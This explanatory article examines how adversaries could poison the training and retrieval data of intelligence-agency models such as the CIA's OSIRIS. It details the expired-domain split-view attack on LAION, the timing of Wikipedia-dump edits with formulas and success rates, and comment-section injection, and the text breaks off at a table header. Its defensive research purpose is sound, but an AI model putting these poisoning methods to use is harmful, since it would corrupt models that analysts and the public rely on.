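# Planting content on the web and social media to poison open-source intelligence models

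## How open-source intelligence systems learn from public data

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information, such as newspapers, broadcasts, web pages, social media posts, satellite images and commercial datasets. Intelligence agencies and their contractors use machine-learning models to sort, translate and summarise this material. Many of those models were trained on the public web, where adversaries can also publish. Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers have to break into most software to change how it behaves, but they may be able to poison a model that trains on public pages just by publishing content online.

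Much of the public detail about such systems comes from the United States, where the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates an intelligence community of 18 organisations. ODNI's *The INT of First Resort*, the community's strategy for open-source intelligence (OSINT) for 2024 to 2026, defines OSINT more strictly than everyday usage does. The information must come exclusively from public or commercial sources and address a specific intelligence priority, requirement or gap. A copied Telegram channel is therefore only raw material until someone uses it to address one of those needs.

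The CIA director is formally responsible for OSINT across the intelligence community and delegates the daily work to the head of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* (2015), the unit grew out of the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which gathered and translated world news for half a century. The Open Source Center succeeded that service in 2005 and became the Open Source Enterprise in October 2015, within the CIA's new Directorate of Digital Innovation.

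*Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024) summarised a June 2024 roundtable of officials and private practitioners. Jason Barrett, ODNI's OSINT executive, said that open sources could satisfy 60 to 70 per cent of US intelligence requirements. Brad Ahlskog of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the share might be as high as 80 per cent. Both were estimating potential, and the participants broadly agreed that OSINT deserved more money.

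The strategy commits the agencies to listing the open-source data they acquire in a central catalogue and to adopting machine learning faster, with early tests on unclassified systems. Sharing data saves money, but a contaminated dataset would reach every agency that uses it. This risk is inferred from the design, not from a reported incident. ODNI warned about the provenance and validity of open-source information, and about inaccuracies and hallucinations in generative AI, but the public text does not discuss poisoned training data.

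### From web page to analyst

No agency has published the full design of its system, but any such system has to collect material, filter it, label at least some of it, train models, retrieve whatever is relevant to a question, summarise it and give the result to an analyst.

Collection relies on crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages in bulk, and on feeds from platforms and data vendors. Poulson reported in *Head of CIA OSINT emphasizes centrality of Twitter and Telegram surveillance* that Randy Nixon, as director of the Open Source Enterprise, stressed those two platforms in a webinar. At the 2024 roundtable, however, Nixon said that people define OSINT too narrowly as social media, when much of the most useful public material is still print, broadcast and radio. The mix of sources affects how easily an adversary can poison the data, because a stranger can open a Telegram channel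 in minutes, while getting a false story onto an established radio station takes more work unless the adversary owns the station.

US law also limits the data that intelligence agencies can collect. *A Practitioner's Perspective*, an article published by the CIA, relays the argument that restrictions on collecting data about US persons prevent the agencies from using large portions of commercially available information. Some former officers would therefore give more of the open-source work to outside organisations. Sam Gordy of the defence-information company Janes argued for privatising nearly all of it. He listed detecting disinformation among the difficulties, but thought specialist firms could handle it by coordinating with the agencies.

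Next, software filters out duplicates, spam, text in unwanted languages and text that scores badly for quality. The quality score often comes from a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. It measures whether a page resembles good text, not whether the page is true, so a fluent false article can pass while an honest but clumsily written eyewitness post fails.

At the labelling stage, people or programs tag the data by topic, place, sentiment or reliability. People cannot read everything, so developers often use weak labels, which a rule or another model assigns. A rule might tag every post that names a certain militia as a report of armed activity. Outsiders who write posts can therefore influence the labels as well as the text, because the rule acts on the words they choose.

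Training then adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A language model learns by predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document, and a classifier learns by predicting each item's label. Training does not check whether the examples are true. In the simplest version, it reduces the average error over all *N* examples, so each example counts for 1/*N* of the total whether it is honest or planted, and ten near-copies that get past the duplicate filter count as ten examples.

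Retrieval happens later, when an analyst asks a question. A search program compares the question with an index of stored documents and passes the closest matches to a language model. The model then writes a summary of them, ideally with citations. The analyst can open the original documents or, if time is short, rely on the summary alone.

### OSIRIS

The best-known working example is OSIRIS, which the CIA's Open Source Enterprise built for the whole intelligence community. According to Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT*, Nixon described a chatbot that would summarise open-source material, supply citations and answer questions. He said in the 2023 news report *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China* that users would be able to see the original source of what they were reading. The agency did not say which model it would use. OSIRIS reached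 initial operational capability in 2023, according to Pulju.

By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 U.S. intelligence agencies were using OSIRIS, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024). It ran on unclassified data that was publicly or commercially available, and wrote annotated summaries. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, said it used several models from commercial suppliers he would not name. In an interview Fortune (2024) published a few days earlier, he called OSIRIS the only enterprise-scale large language model the CIA had publicly disclosed. He said the agency used other algorithms to process huge amounts of foreign-language content, including video.

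Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital innovation directorate until early 2024, describes OSIRIS in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. The OSINT that its language model summarises is already the output of other AI workflows, and the CIA uses AI for triage, translation and transcription. An error in triage can keep a document from reaching the language model, and a mistranslation reaches it looking like ordinary source text. As a safeguard, the system builds on curated data, and subject experts guide it. Ewbank is firm that OSIRIS does not produce analytic products and only helps specialists make sense of the volume of material. The Open Source Enterprise does produce such products, as Nixon told the roundtable, so a mistaken summary could still find its way into one through the person who read it.

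The CIA has not disclosed whether it retrains any part of OSIRIS. It may use the commercial models as supplied or fine-tune them, meaning train them further on its own material. It also has not said how often suppliers' new versions replace old ones, or whether analysts' corrections are used to update the upstream classifiers. Outsiders can therefore only guess whether planted posts have changed, or could change, the weights of OSIRIS.

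OSIRIS's recent status is only a little clearer. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (2026) describes it as in use across all 18 agencies, but appears to rely on older accounts, including Ewbank's 2025 paper. It also reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced plans in April for AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft and edit. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a CIA reorganisation moved open-source work out of the former digital innovation directorate. The DIA has meanwhile expanded its use of AI to sift large volumes of data and automate reporting, according to *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026).

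In November 2026 the CIA and ODNI discovered that hackers had breached an unclassified system for open-source analysis, as Starks (2026) reported in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*. The New York Times, as summarized in WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026), reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was also a victim. None of these accounts identifies the system, which may or may not have been OSIRIS, or describes tampering with data. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that an intruder who sees what analysts search for learns US priorities and blind spots. That knowledge would also help an adversary choose which subjects to plant material about. Bernstein added that these networks are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet.

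### Three routes into the system

Public data can influence a system like OSIRIS through its base model's pretraining, the agency's own later training, and retrieval. Both kinds of training change the model's weights, but retrieval does not.

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a developer trains a language model on a very large body of text. An agency inherits the results of that training whether it buys a commercial model or uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and a developer that publishes the weights doesn't have to publish the training data. The text usually includes a crawl, which is a bulk automated copy of web pages. The best-known public source of crawls is Common Crawl, a US non-profit founded in 2007 that lets anyone download its archives for free. It releases a new crawl about once a month, typically containing more than two billion pages,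 which is a large sample of the web but far from all of it.

Developers rarely use a release unaltered. In its 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3, OpenAI reported that it filtered 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl, dating from 2016 to 2019, from 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. The filtered text supplied about 60 per cent of the training mix. A page that went online in 2016 could thus influence a model four years later if it passed the filter. Researchers have since audited Common Crawl's archives for propaganda. Nobody has named the models inside OSIRIS, so it is unknown whether they learned from these archives, but so many developers have used Common Crawl that it would be surprising if none had.

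The agency's own training uses far smaller datasets. It might fine-tune a language model on past reports, or retrain a classifier as slang, place names and military units change. The agency chooses this data and can inspect it, which is an advantage over buying a finished model. But because the datasets are small, each planted item has more influence. A hundred planted posts make up 0.000005 per cent of a crawl of two billion pages, but 1 per cent of a set of 10,000 labelled posts. If the agency retrains on a schedule with freshly collected material, the attacker also gets repeated chances, and the effect of one round may carry into the next.

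A model that uses retrieval reads pages from an index or the live web when it answers a question. Planting pages for it to find is called retrieval poisoning. This can work within hours of publication, without a training run, and it stops working once someone removes the page from the index. But if the agency stores a summary that repeats the planted claim and later trains the model on it, the claim enters the model's weights. The promise that OSIRIS will give sourced answers suggests that it retrieves documents when asked a question. If so, retrieval poisoning is the route that requires the fewest assumptions about how the CIA runs the system.

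Deceiving human readers with planted content is older than open-source intelligence models. *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India's Security Strategy* (Ray Goswami, 2026) gives two examples from 2022. Ukraine's armed forces used open sources to run a disinformation campaign called "Kherson First", which played on what Russian commanders already believed about Ukrainian plans and kept them off balance during the Kherson and Kharkiv offensives. Russian handlers built an online history for an operative posing as "Viktor Muller Ferreira", so that anyone who checked his background would find one. Both deceptions targeted people. Automated searches and crawls could also pick up the same pages, but fooling a person is not evidence that the pages would fool a model.

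Official discussions do not always distinguish poisoned training data from poisoned search results. The US Army War College's podcast War Room advertises an episode on OSINT with the claim that adversaries are successfully "polluting specific AI platforms" to make them hallucinate. The claim shows that people close to the profession are worried, but the episode page names no platform or incident, and the phrase could describe either kind of poisoning.

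### Why an uncontrolled source is a problem for training

Intelligence scholar Philip Davies makes an argument about the weakness of open sources that also applies to models. In a 2024 book chapter quoted by Ray Goswami, Davies argues that OSINT is not a "controlled source", meaning one whose origin and handling the intelligence service can vouch for, or at least knows in detail. A web page or Telegram channel is often "far more opaque in provenance", yet carries the same risk that a hostile service directs it, with or without its author's knowledge.

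Davies was writing about analysts who produce current intelligence, the quick reports that tell policymakers what is happening now. These analysts may have only minutes to write a report. Classified reporting takes longer to arrive and check, so analysts rely on open sources, and in Davies's view they have no time for the structured methods they apply elsewhere. Ray Goswami adds that the first report a policymaker hears tends to anchor later judgement, even when better information follows.

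Applying the argument to training data is an inference, but the difficulty seems, if anything, worse there. An officer who runs a human agent can test him, compare his reports with others and keep a record of when he was right. If the agent turns out to be working for the other side, the service can find and withdraw every report that relied on him. A training set may contain millions of documents that nobody has vouched for individually, and developers often strip away the author, the date and the surrounding page before training begins. The finished weights contain no record of what each document contributed. An agency can delete a planted source from its retrieval index, but if the source was in the training data of a model the agency has already bought, the dependable remedy is to train again without it, which only the supplier can do.

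Scale offers some protection. On a heavily covered subject, planted pages compete with many honest ones, so the overall picture can be roughly right without depending on any one source. That protection fails in a data void, a subject with so little reliable material that a few planted pages dominate. Intelligence agencies spend much of their time on such subjects, such as a minor armed group, a provincial official, or a port that nobody wrote about until last month. Pulju's article notes that CIA authors had already raised the problem of validating sources in 1958 and again in 1963, when the sources were Soviet periodicals and radio. An analyst who came to distrust a journal then could stop citing it.

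## Altering the pages and snapshots that training datasets are built from

Anyone can publish a web page, but they can't be sure that a crawler will copy it or that the copy will end up in a training set. For years, most researchers on data poisoning assumed that an attacker had already changed some training examples, then measured the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how someone with very little money could reliably get content into well-known datasets.

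A team from Google, the university ETH Zurich, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Robust Intelligence released the paper in February 2023 and published a revised version at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The paper describes two attacks. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it, so anyone who downloads the content later gets something different from what the curator saw. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a public source shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot captures the edit before anyone reverts it.

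The attacker in the study has few resources and no inside knowledge. He can read a dataset's published list of web addresses, but he can't add to it or change its captions and labels. Everyone else behaves honestly. The measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and several of the datasets have changed since then.

### Why image datasets are lists of addresses

LAION-5B is a collection of more than five billion captioned images that would take up several hundred terabytes. LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, never distributed the images themselves. Besides the storage required, copyright and privacy discourage curators from handing out copies of other people's photographs. They instead publish a list of the images' web addresses, each with a caption or label. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that visits every address and saves what it finds.

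The dataset's list of image addresses stays fixed, but the content at those addresses can change. A curator may have run filters over an image in 2021, but a user who downloads the dataset in 2023 gets whatever its address serves then.

Expired domains make this gap cheap to exploit. Domain names are leased, and if the holder stops renewing, anyone can take over the name and decide what every address under it returns. Criminals were buying expired domains to steal data or spread malware long before anyone applied the method to training data. They bought the old domains of defunct banks and domains from which other websites still loaded program code. An attacker poisoning a dataset doesn't need to know when a victim will download it, because every download during the lease gets the new content.

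The attacker can't change the captions in the list, so to make a model associate a certain picture with a certain word, he has to find expired domains whose captions already contain that word. He can search for them because the list is public. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a local copy of LAION-400M, and replacing 1,000 images per target was enough to fool the trained model in most cases.

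### Counting the domains for sale

Carlini and colleagues counted a domain as expired if the domain name system, the internet's address book, had no record of it. A brief outage can look like an expiry, so they looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and required all four lookups to fail. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar itself was offering it for sale. They excluded names held by squatters, who buy domains to resell them, because getting one is often slow and expensive. To see what a budget would buy, the team ranked the domains by the number of dataset images each hosted per dollar and worked down from the top.

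The table gives the results for the ten datasets at a budget of US$1,000. VGG Face, FaceScrub and PubFig link photographs to people's names, mostly those of celebrities. The other seven pair images with captions that a program took from web pages. The last column includes what changed after the team warned the maintainers.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month | Hashes of the image files |
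|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 | added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | at least 4 | added after the warning |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | at least 2 | added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 | perceptual only |
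| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 | added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | at least 33 | added after the warning |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 | added after the warning |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 | none |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 | present, rarely checked |
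| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 | present, rarely checked |

The download figure for Conceptual 12M comes from the February 2023 version of the paper by Carlini and colleagues, because the revised version's table leaves that cell empty. The earlier version assumed a budget of $10,000, so the shares of each dataset that an attacker could buy are higher there and not comparable with the shares given here. The revised text still quotes a range of 0.02 to 0.79 per cent, which matches the $10,000 budget. At $1,000, the range is 0.01 to 0.61 per cent.

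More of the domains that host older datasets have expired, so a larger share of those datasets' images sits on domains that are for sale. The share is highest for the face-recognition sets, but these are small, and 0.61 per cent of FaceScrub is only about 600 pictures. A few hundred pictures could still matter, because each is labelled with a person's name. Someone who replaced one person's photographs with another's might teach a system to confuse the two. Carlini and colleagues did not test that, and no agency has disclosed whether it trained on these sets.

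The paper's best-known figure is even lower, at $60 a year. At July 2023 prices, that would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. This is 40,000 of LAION-400M's 400 million images, at about 0.15 cents each, or nearly 75,000 images in COYO-700M. The team also bought domains. In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, the abstract of a 2023 talk, Carlini said that these domains gave them control of 0.01 per cent of each dataset.

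A dataset can be vulnerable as soon as it is released. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, while the research was under way, and the team checked it the same day. An attacker could already have gained control of 0.1 per cent of its images by buying domains for less than $1,000 in total. The curators had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, and some of the earliest domains had lapsed before they finished.

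### Who was still downloading

Changing an image only affects people who download it afterwards. If everyone interested in a 2018 dataset had saved a copy in 2018, buying its expired domains in 2022 would have no effect. To see whether people were still downloading the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three at random, and logged every request for a year from August 2022. Their server answered each image request with an ordinary "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing. The home page offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody accepted.

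About 15 million requests arrived each month, some from web crawlers and other visitors who were not downloading a dataset. The team counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on the team's six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of the address's requests to those domains also had to be for images in that dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, 2,401 internet addresses requested images in a typical month and only 64 met both conditions. These strict conditions miss anyone who spreads a download over several machines, but the team still counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

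The largest datasets had few complete downloads because users mostly download smaller subsets, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. People who downloaded only a subset did not count as downloaders of the full dataset, although they were fetching images from the same domains.

To check whether anyone had already carried out the attack, the team also searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. Among domains hosting more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one, which belonged to a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but some 183 million of its images, about 45 per cent, had changed in some way by August 2022, and the team could inspect only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved. That sample would probably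 have revealed a large, careless attack but could easily have missed one aimed at a few hundred images.

The conference reviewers had a different objection, which the revised paper prints. The attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so they thought it exposed no fundamental flaw or new kind of weakness. The authors replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked the checks, and that three more, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had been released without them after the first version of the paper appeared. The reviewers were right that the remedy was decades old, but the paper set out to show that poisoning was practical, and it remains practical as long as nobody applies the remedy.

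### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia dump

Wikipedia is harder to poison by making an edit and waiting for it to be collected, because volunteers revert most vandalism quickly. It is also a more valuable target, since it supplied over 75 per cent of the words in the training data for BERT, an early Google language model, and many task-specific datasets draw on it.

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and offers complete copies, called dumps, for download. A developer who trains on Wikipedia therefore trains on the articles as they stood when the dump captured them. If an article contains an error for only ten minutes but the dump captures it during that time, the error stays in that dump even after editors correct the article.

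When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, English Wikipedia made a dump on the 1st and the 20th of each month. The system divided the articles by identification number among several parallel programs, each of which worked through its share in order at a steady pace. The whole job took nearly a day, so an attacker who knew only the date would mistime edits to most articles by hours.

Two regularities narrow this down. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the start time of each dump as it ran, and the programs kept almost the same pace from one dump to the next. An article that came up nine hours after the start last time would come up about nine hours after the start this time. As a formula:

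*predicted capture time = start of this dump + (capture time in the last dump − start of the last dump)*

The dumps don't record when they captured each article, so the team reconstructed the earlier capture times from the edit history, which timestamps every edit. If a dump contains one edit to an article but not the next, the capture happened between the two. Those edits can be days apart on a rarely edited article, but articles are captured in a fixed order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. For example, one program might capture articles 500, 501 and 502 in turn. If the dump includes an edit made to article 500 at 10:00 but lacks an edit made to article 502 at 10:40, the program reached article 501 between those times. Repeating this for every article gives a narrow interval for each capture, and the team fitted a straight line through the intervals to estimate each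 article's capture time. On average, the estimate was within 27 minutes of the true time.

Using those times to predict the next dump added an error of about 30 minutes in most cases. The predictions tended to be late because the programs sped up slightly from one dump to the next. Overall, an attacker could expect to place an edit within about an hour of the capture.

### How many edits would survive

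The team also needed to know how long a bad edit lasts. Vandalising Wikipedia to find out would have been unethical, so they studied past edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by the words editors typically use in their comments, and assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it. About half of the bad edits were reverted within five minutes, but about 35 per cent lasted more than half an hour, 32 per cent more than an hour, and about 10 per cent more than a day.

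An attacker who edits too late misses the capture, and one who edits too early gives the volunteers time to revert. The team expressed this trade-off as a sum over all articles:

*A*(*a*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ) × *m*ᵢ

Here *D* is the set of articles, and *a* is a shift, the same for every article, that moves each edit earlier or later than the predicted capture time. For article *i*, *p*ᵢ is the probability that someone reverts the edit before the latest possible capture time, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the attacker edits no later than the earliest possible capture time and 0 otherwise. *A*(*a*) is the share of edits that would end up in the dump.

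An example with invented times shows how strict this is. Suppose an article's predicted capture time is 14:00, and it was actually captured at some point between 13:40 and 14:20. With a shift of 30 minutes, the attacker edits at 13:30, which is before 13:40, so *m* is 1. The edit must last 50 minutes, until 14:20. About a third of bad edits last that long, so the article adds about 0.33 to the sum. Suppose a second article is also predicted for 14:00, but its capture could have happened as early as 13:20. The edit at 13:30 might have come too late, so this article adds nothing, even though the edit might have been in time. The average over the two articles is about 0.17.

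The team tried many values of *a* on the real data and took the best result, which was 0.065. This means an attacker who tried once on every article could have got a bad edit into about 6.5 per cent of them. The figure is far below a third because the calculation counts doubtful cases as failures, and making all the edits earlier to avoid those cases gives volunteers more time to act.

The 6.5 per cent figure is untested, because the team made no edits. It is too high in some respects, because Wikipedia would block an account or internet address that tried to vandalise millions of articles, and the team chose the best shift in timing with hindsight. In other respects it looks too low. It allows one attempt per article, but someone interested in a single article could try again at the next dump. The reversion data also cover only edits that somebody noticed. A subtle change to a date or a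 unit's location should last longer than an obscenity, and some subtle changes are never noticed. Those changes need no timing, and neither do the links to the pro-Russian Pravda network that have appeared in Wikipedia articles.

The result most relevant to intelligence work came when the team repeated the calculation for 35 non-English Wikipedias and found that 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated shares ran from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Smaller Wikipedias produce their dumps faster and change less between dumps, so capture times are easier to predict. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because there is less other text. On this evidence, an agency that trains a model for a language with little material online would be more exposed than one working in English, though the study did not examine any agency's data.

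### Hashes and the images they throw away

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel of an image changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that gives the same string under a modern function such as SHA-256. The curator publishes each image's hash beside its address. The downloader computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if the result doesn't match the published hash. An attacker who later buys the domain can then remove an image from the dataset but can't replace it.

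The check also rejects any image that has been changed harmlessly. Websites resize their pictures, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these changes alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and compared them with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Checking hashes would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and leave a third of the original dataset. That is a large loss to accept for protection against an attack that nobody has yet observed.

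A perceptual hash, by contrast, stays roughly the same when a picture changes only slightly, and COYO-700M includes one. But an attacker can craft an image that looks different to a model and still produces the expected hash, so the team did not consider perceptual hashing a real defence.

Publishing hashes of a dataset's images helps only if download programs check them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes but no official download program. The team found that only one of the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset could check the hashes. For the larger datasets, the team added an optional check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets then published hashes of their images. LAION-400M's maintainers kept the use of hashes optional because, according to the team, many people prefer an accurate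 model to a secure one.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B. According to LAION (2024), it had computed hashes for the images in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. It compared these hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, which allowed it to remove 2,236 suspect links without opening them. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes the replacement as a list of web addresses and file hashes that contains no images. LAION still offered it in June 2026, with 5.5 billion pairs.

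Users must state their affiliation before downloading Re-LAION-5B's list of image addresses. This will hardly stop an attacker, because the old list was public for well over a year and the new one adds nothing to it. All the addresses come from crawls up to September 2022, so more of the domains have probably expired since the team counted them. LAION says that comparing hashes lets only previously checked images into a training set, but this works only if users turn the comparison on. COYO-700M and VGG Face were not among the six datasets that adopted cryptographic hashes.

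A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash. Nobody had saved the original image files of LAION-400M, so its hashes must come from a later download, and any image an attacker had swapped before that download would pass the check.

### Making snapshots harder to time

Wikipedia can't use hashes this way because its articles are supposed to change. Carlini and colleagues instead proposed changing how Wikipedia makes its dumps.

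One proposal was to capture the articles in random order. An attacker would then not know when during the day a given article would be captured, and would have to keep a bad edit in place throughout the dump to be sure it was captured. The researchers put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours, although detection typically takes a few minutes and slow cases raise the average. An edit that lasts 2.5 hours covers about a tenth of a 24-hour dump, and they estimated that random ordering would protect 89.5 per cent of articles. The change would add little time, since the dump already took nearly a day. It fails against an attacker who uses a series of accounts to restore the false text each time a volunteer removes it.

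The other proposal was to hold each article for a while after capturing it and apply any corrections trusted editors made during that time before releasing the dump. Half of all bad edits disappear within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so a one-day hold would leave 10 per cent of them in the dump instead of 50 per cent. The text would be a day older, which hardly matters for a dump that people use for weeks. The difficult part is deciding whom to trust, since an attacker whose corrections counted could use the waiting period to delete accurate text. Neither proposal helps much on neglected articles or in languages with few editors, where false text can last for weeks.

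Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, and government guidance on AI data security now lists both attacks. The dumps have since changed, though apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a January 2026 decision to publish a new kind of export, which Wikimedia describes as more stable, and to drop the second dump each month. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now recommends the new files and marks the old text dumps as deprecated, but the old system still produces the file of current articles, which developers commonly use for training.

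The new system instead builds the files from a large internal table of page text, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. The foundation updates its table of current pages daily, and a separate job checks for edits that were missed or recorded wrongly. Because that job makes the copy complete, the copy also includes vandalism. Wikimedia's notices about the change mention neither a random order nor a waiting period for review.

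It is therefore unclear whether frontrunning has become harder. If the export uses a single moment's version of the table, the article-by-article timing from 2022 no longer works, but an attacker would have only one cut-off time to learn. One dump a month gives the attacker fewer chances, but each successful edit stays in the newest dump for longer. Nobody seems to have repeated the 6.5 per cent calculation for the new files.

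### Which results apply to a private crawl

The two attacks were reliable because dataset builders published either what they would copy or when they would copy it. An intelligence agency that runs its own crawl usually publishes neither, which weakens frontrunning more than the other attack. Suppose an agency copies a certain Wikipedia article once a month, at a time that outsiders can't predict. A month has about 720 hours, so a false edit that stays online for an hour has about a 1 in 720 chance of being copied, and one that stays online for five minutes has about a 1 in 8,600 chance.

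The advantage disappears if the agency collects continuously. A system that checks a page every ten minutes will capture nearly any edit that lasts longer than that, so the attacker doesn't have to predict when the page will be collected. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers both a bulk copy that customers refresh on their own schedule and a stream of every change as it happens. A customer on the stream receives the correction as well as the false edit, so the damage depends on which versions it keeps. An agency could wait a day before using new edits for training, as the team suggested for Wikipedia itself. The delay would do little harm to training. An analyst following a battle might not accept it, but could read the live version instead.

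An attacker can exploit expired domains even without a public list of an agency's sources. An agency might vet a provincial newspaper's website, add it to its regular sources and still be collecting from it two years later, after the paper has closed and somebody else has bought the domain. The buyer could guess that the agency uses the site if any specialist on the province would follow the newspaper. He couldn't confirm this from a public list, as he could with LAION-400M, but the requests his server receives might provide evidence. Carlini and colleagues recognised dataset downloaders from the pattern of their requests, and the owner of several such sites could look for a visitor that returns to all of them. This scenario is inferred from how the attack works, and there is no public report of anyone doing it to an agency. As a partial defence, an agency could check when its sources' domains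 last changed hands, as Carlini and colleagues did when searching for past attacks, and vet any that have a new owner.

An agency that collects its data privately can also more easily close the gap between listing pages and downloading them. If it saves each page when it first collects it, then labels and trains on the saved copy, later changes to the website can't affect the training set. It also doesn't need a hash check that throws away two thirds of the images. The gap reopens if the agency passes a dataset to a partner as a list of links, or if staff label pages one year and download them again the next.

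An agency's own secrecy doesn't protect it from poisoning that reaches it through suppliers. If it buys a model trained on LAION-5B or a Wikipedia dump, the supplier's data was already exposed, because LAION-5B is a public list of links and Wikipedia's dumps follow a public timetable. The agency can ask which dumps the supplier used and whether it checked hashes, but it can't reproduce the download as it was at the time.

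Poisoning is harder for agencies and suppliers to guard against in Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues noted that no trusted first copy of the web exists to compare a crawl against, and no group of editors reviews it. A page can also change completely between two crawls for legitimate reasons. They suggested that developers might trust an item only if many different websites carry it, but left the details to later work. An attacker would then have to control many sites or get text onto other people's sites.

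## Placing text through comment sections, forums and coordinated accounts

Third-party content injection means adding text to other people's websites through public features such as forums and the comment boxes under newspaper articles. An attacker who uses it doesn't have to buy a domain or predict the time of a snapshot, but can't control which pages a crawler copies or which copies a developer keeps.

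*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such text would end up in a training set. The researchers work at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases language models with their training data. They assume the attacker is an ordinary web user with software that posts comments automatically. The attacker can't see a developer's data or code, but can download the filtering programs that some developers publish.

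The team's method, HALFLIFE, treats the path from comment box to training set as a chain of conditions and multiplies their probabilities:

*P*(included) = *P*(injectable) × *P*(captured) × *P*(not filtered)

A page is injectable if a stranger can add text to it. The text counts as captured if it remains after a crawler copies the page and another program extracts the readable text. It counts as not filtered if the page then passes the developer's filters. Each probability is calculated only over pages that met the earlier conditions. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of all crawled pages on which a planted comment would reach the training set.

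### Following a comment into the training set

Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from 200 files of Common Crawl's December 2025 release. They searched the code of each page for signs of a comment system and found comments on 3.4 per cent of pages. Sites that block crawlers were missing from the sample, as they would be from any training set built on the same crawl.

Common Crawl saves the HTML that a server sends, without running the page's scripts. Some content appears only after those scripts run, so the team had to check that comments would be in the saved copy. They set up private copies of WordPress, the software behind most of the comment sections they found, and posted comments automatically. The comments appeared in the HTML as plain text.

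An extraction program then strips out menus and other surrounding material and keeps what looks like the main text. To measure how many comments it keeps, the researchers replaced the real comments in their saved pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The program kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.

The team used the filters from Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Rules first discard pages for reasons such as a blocklisted address, unsuitable length, repetition or too many symbols. A language filter then keeps a page only if a classifier gives it a more than 65 per cent probability of being in English and it contains at least two very common English words. Finally, a quality classifier scores the page, which stays if its score passes the threshold for its topic. A check for duplicate pages made no difference.

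The table applies these rates in turn to the pages in the sample.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left, of 181,857 |
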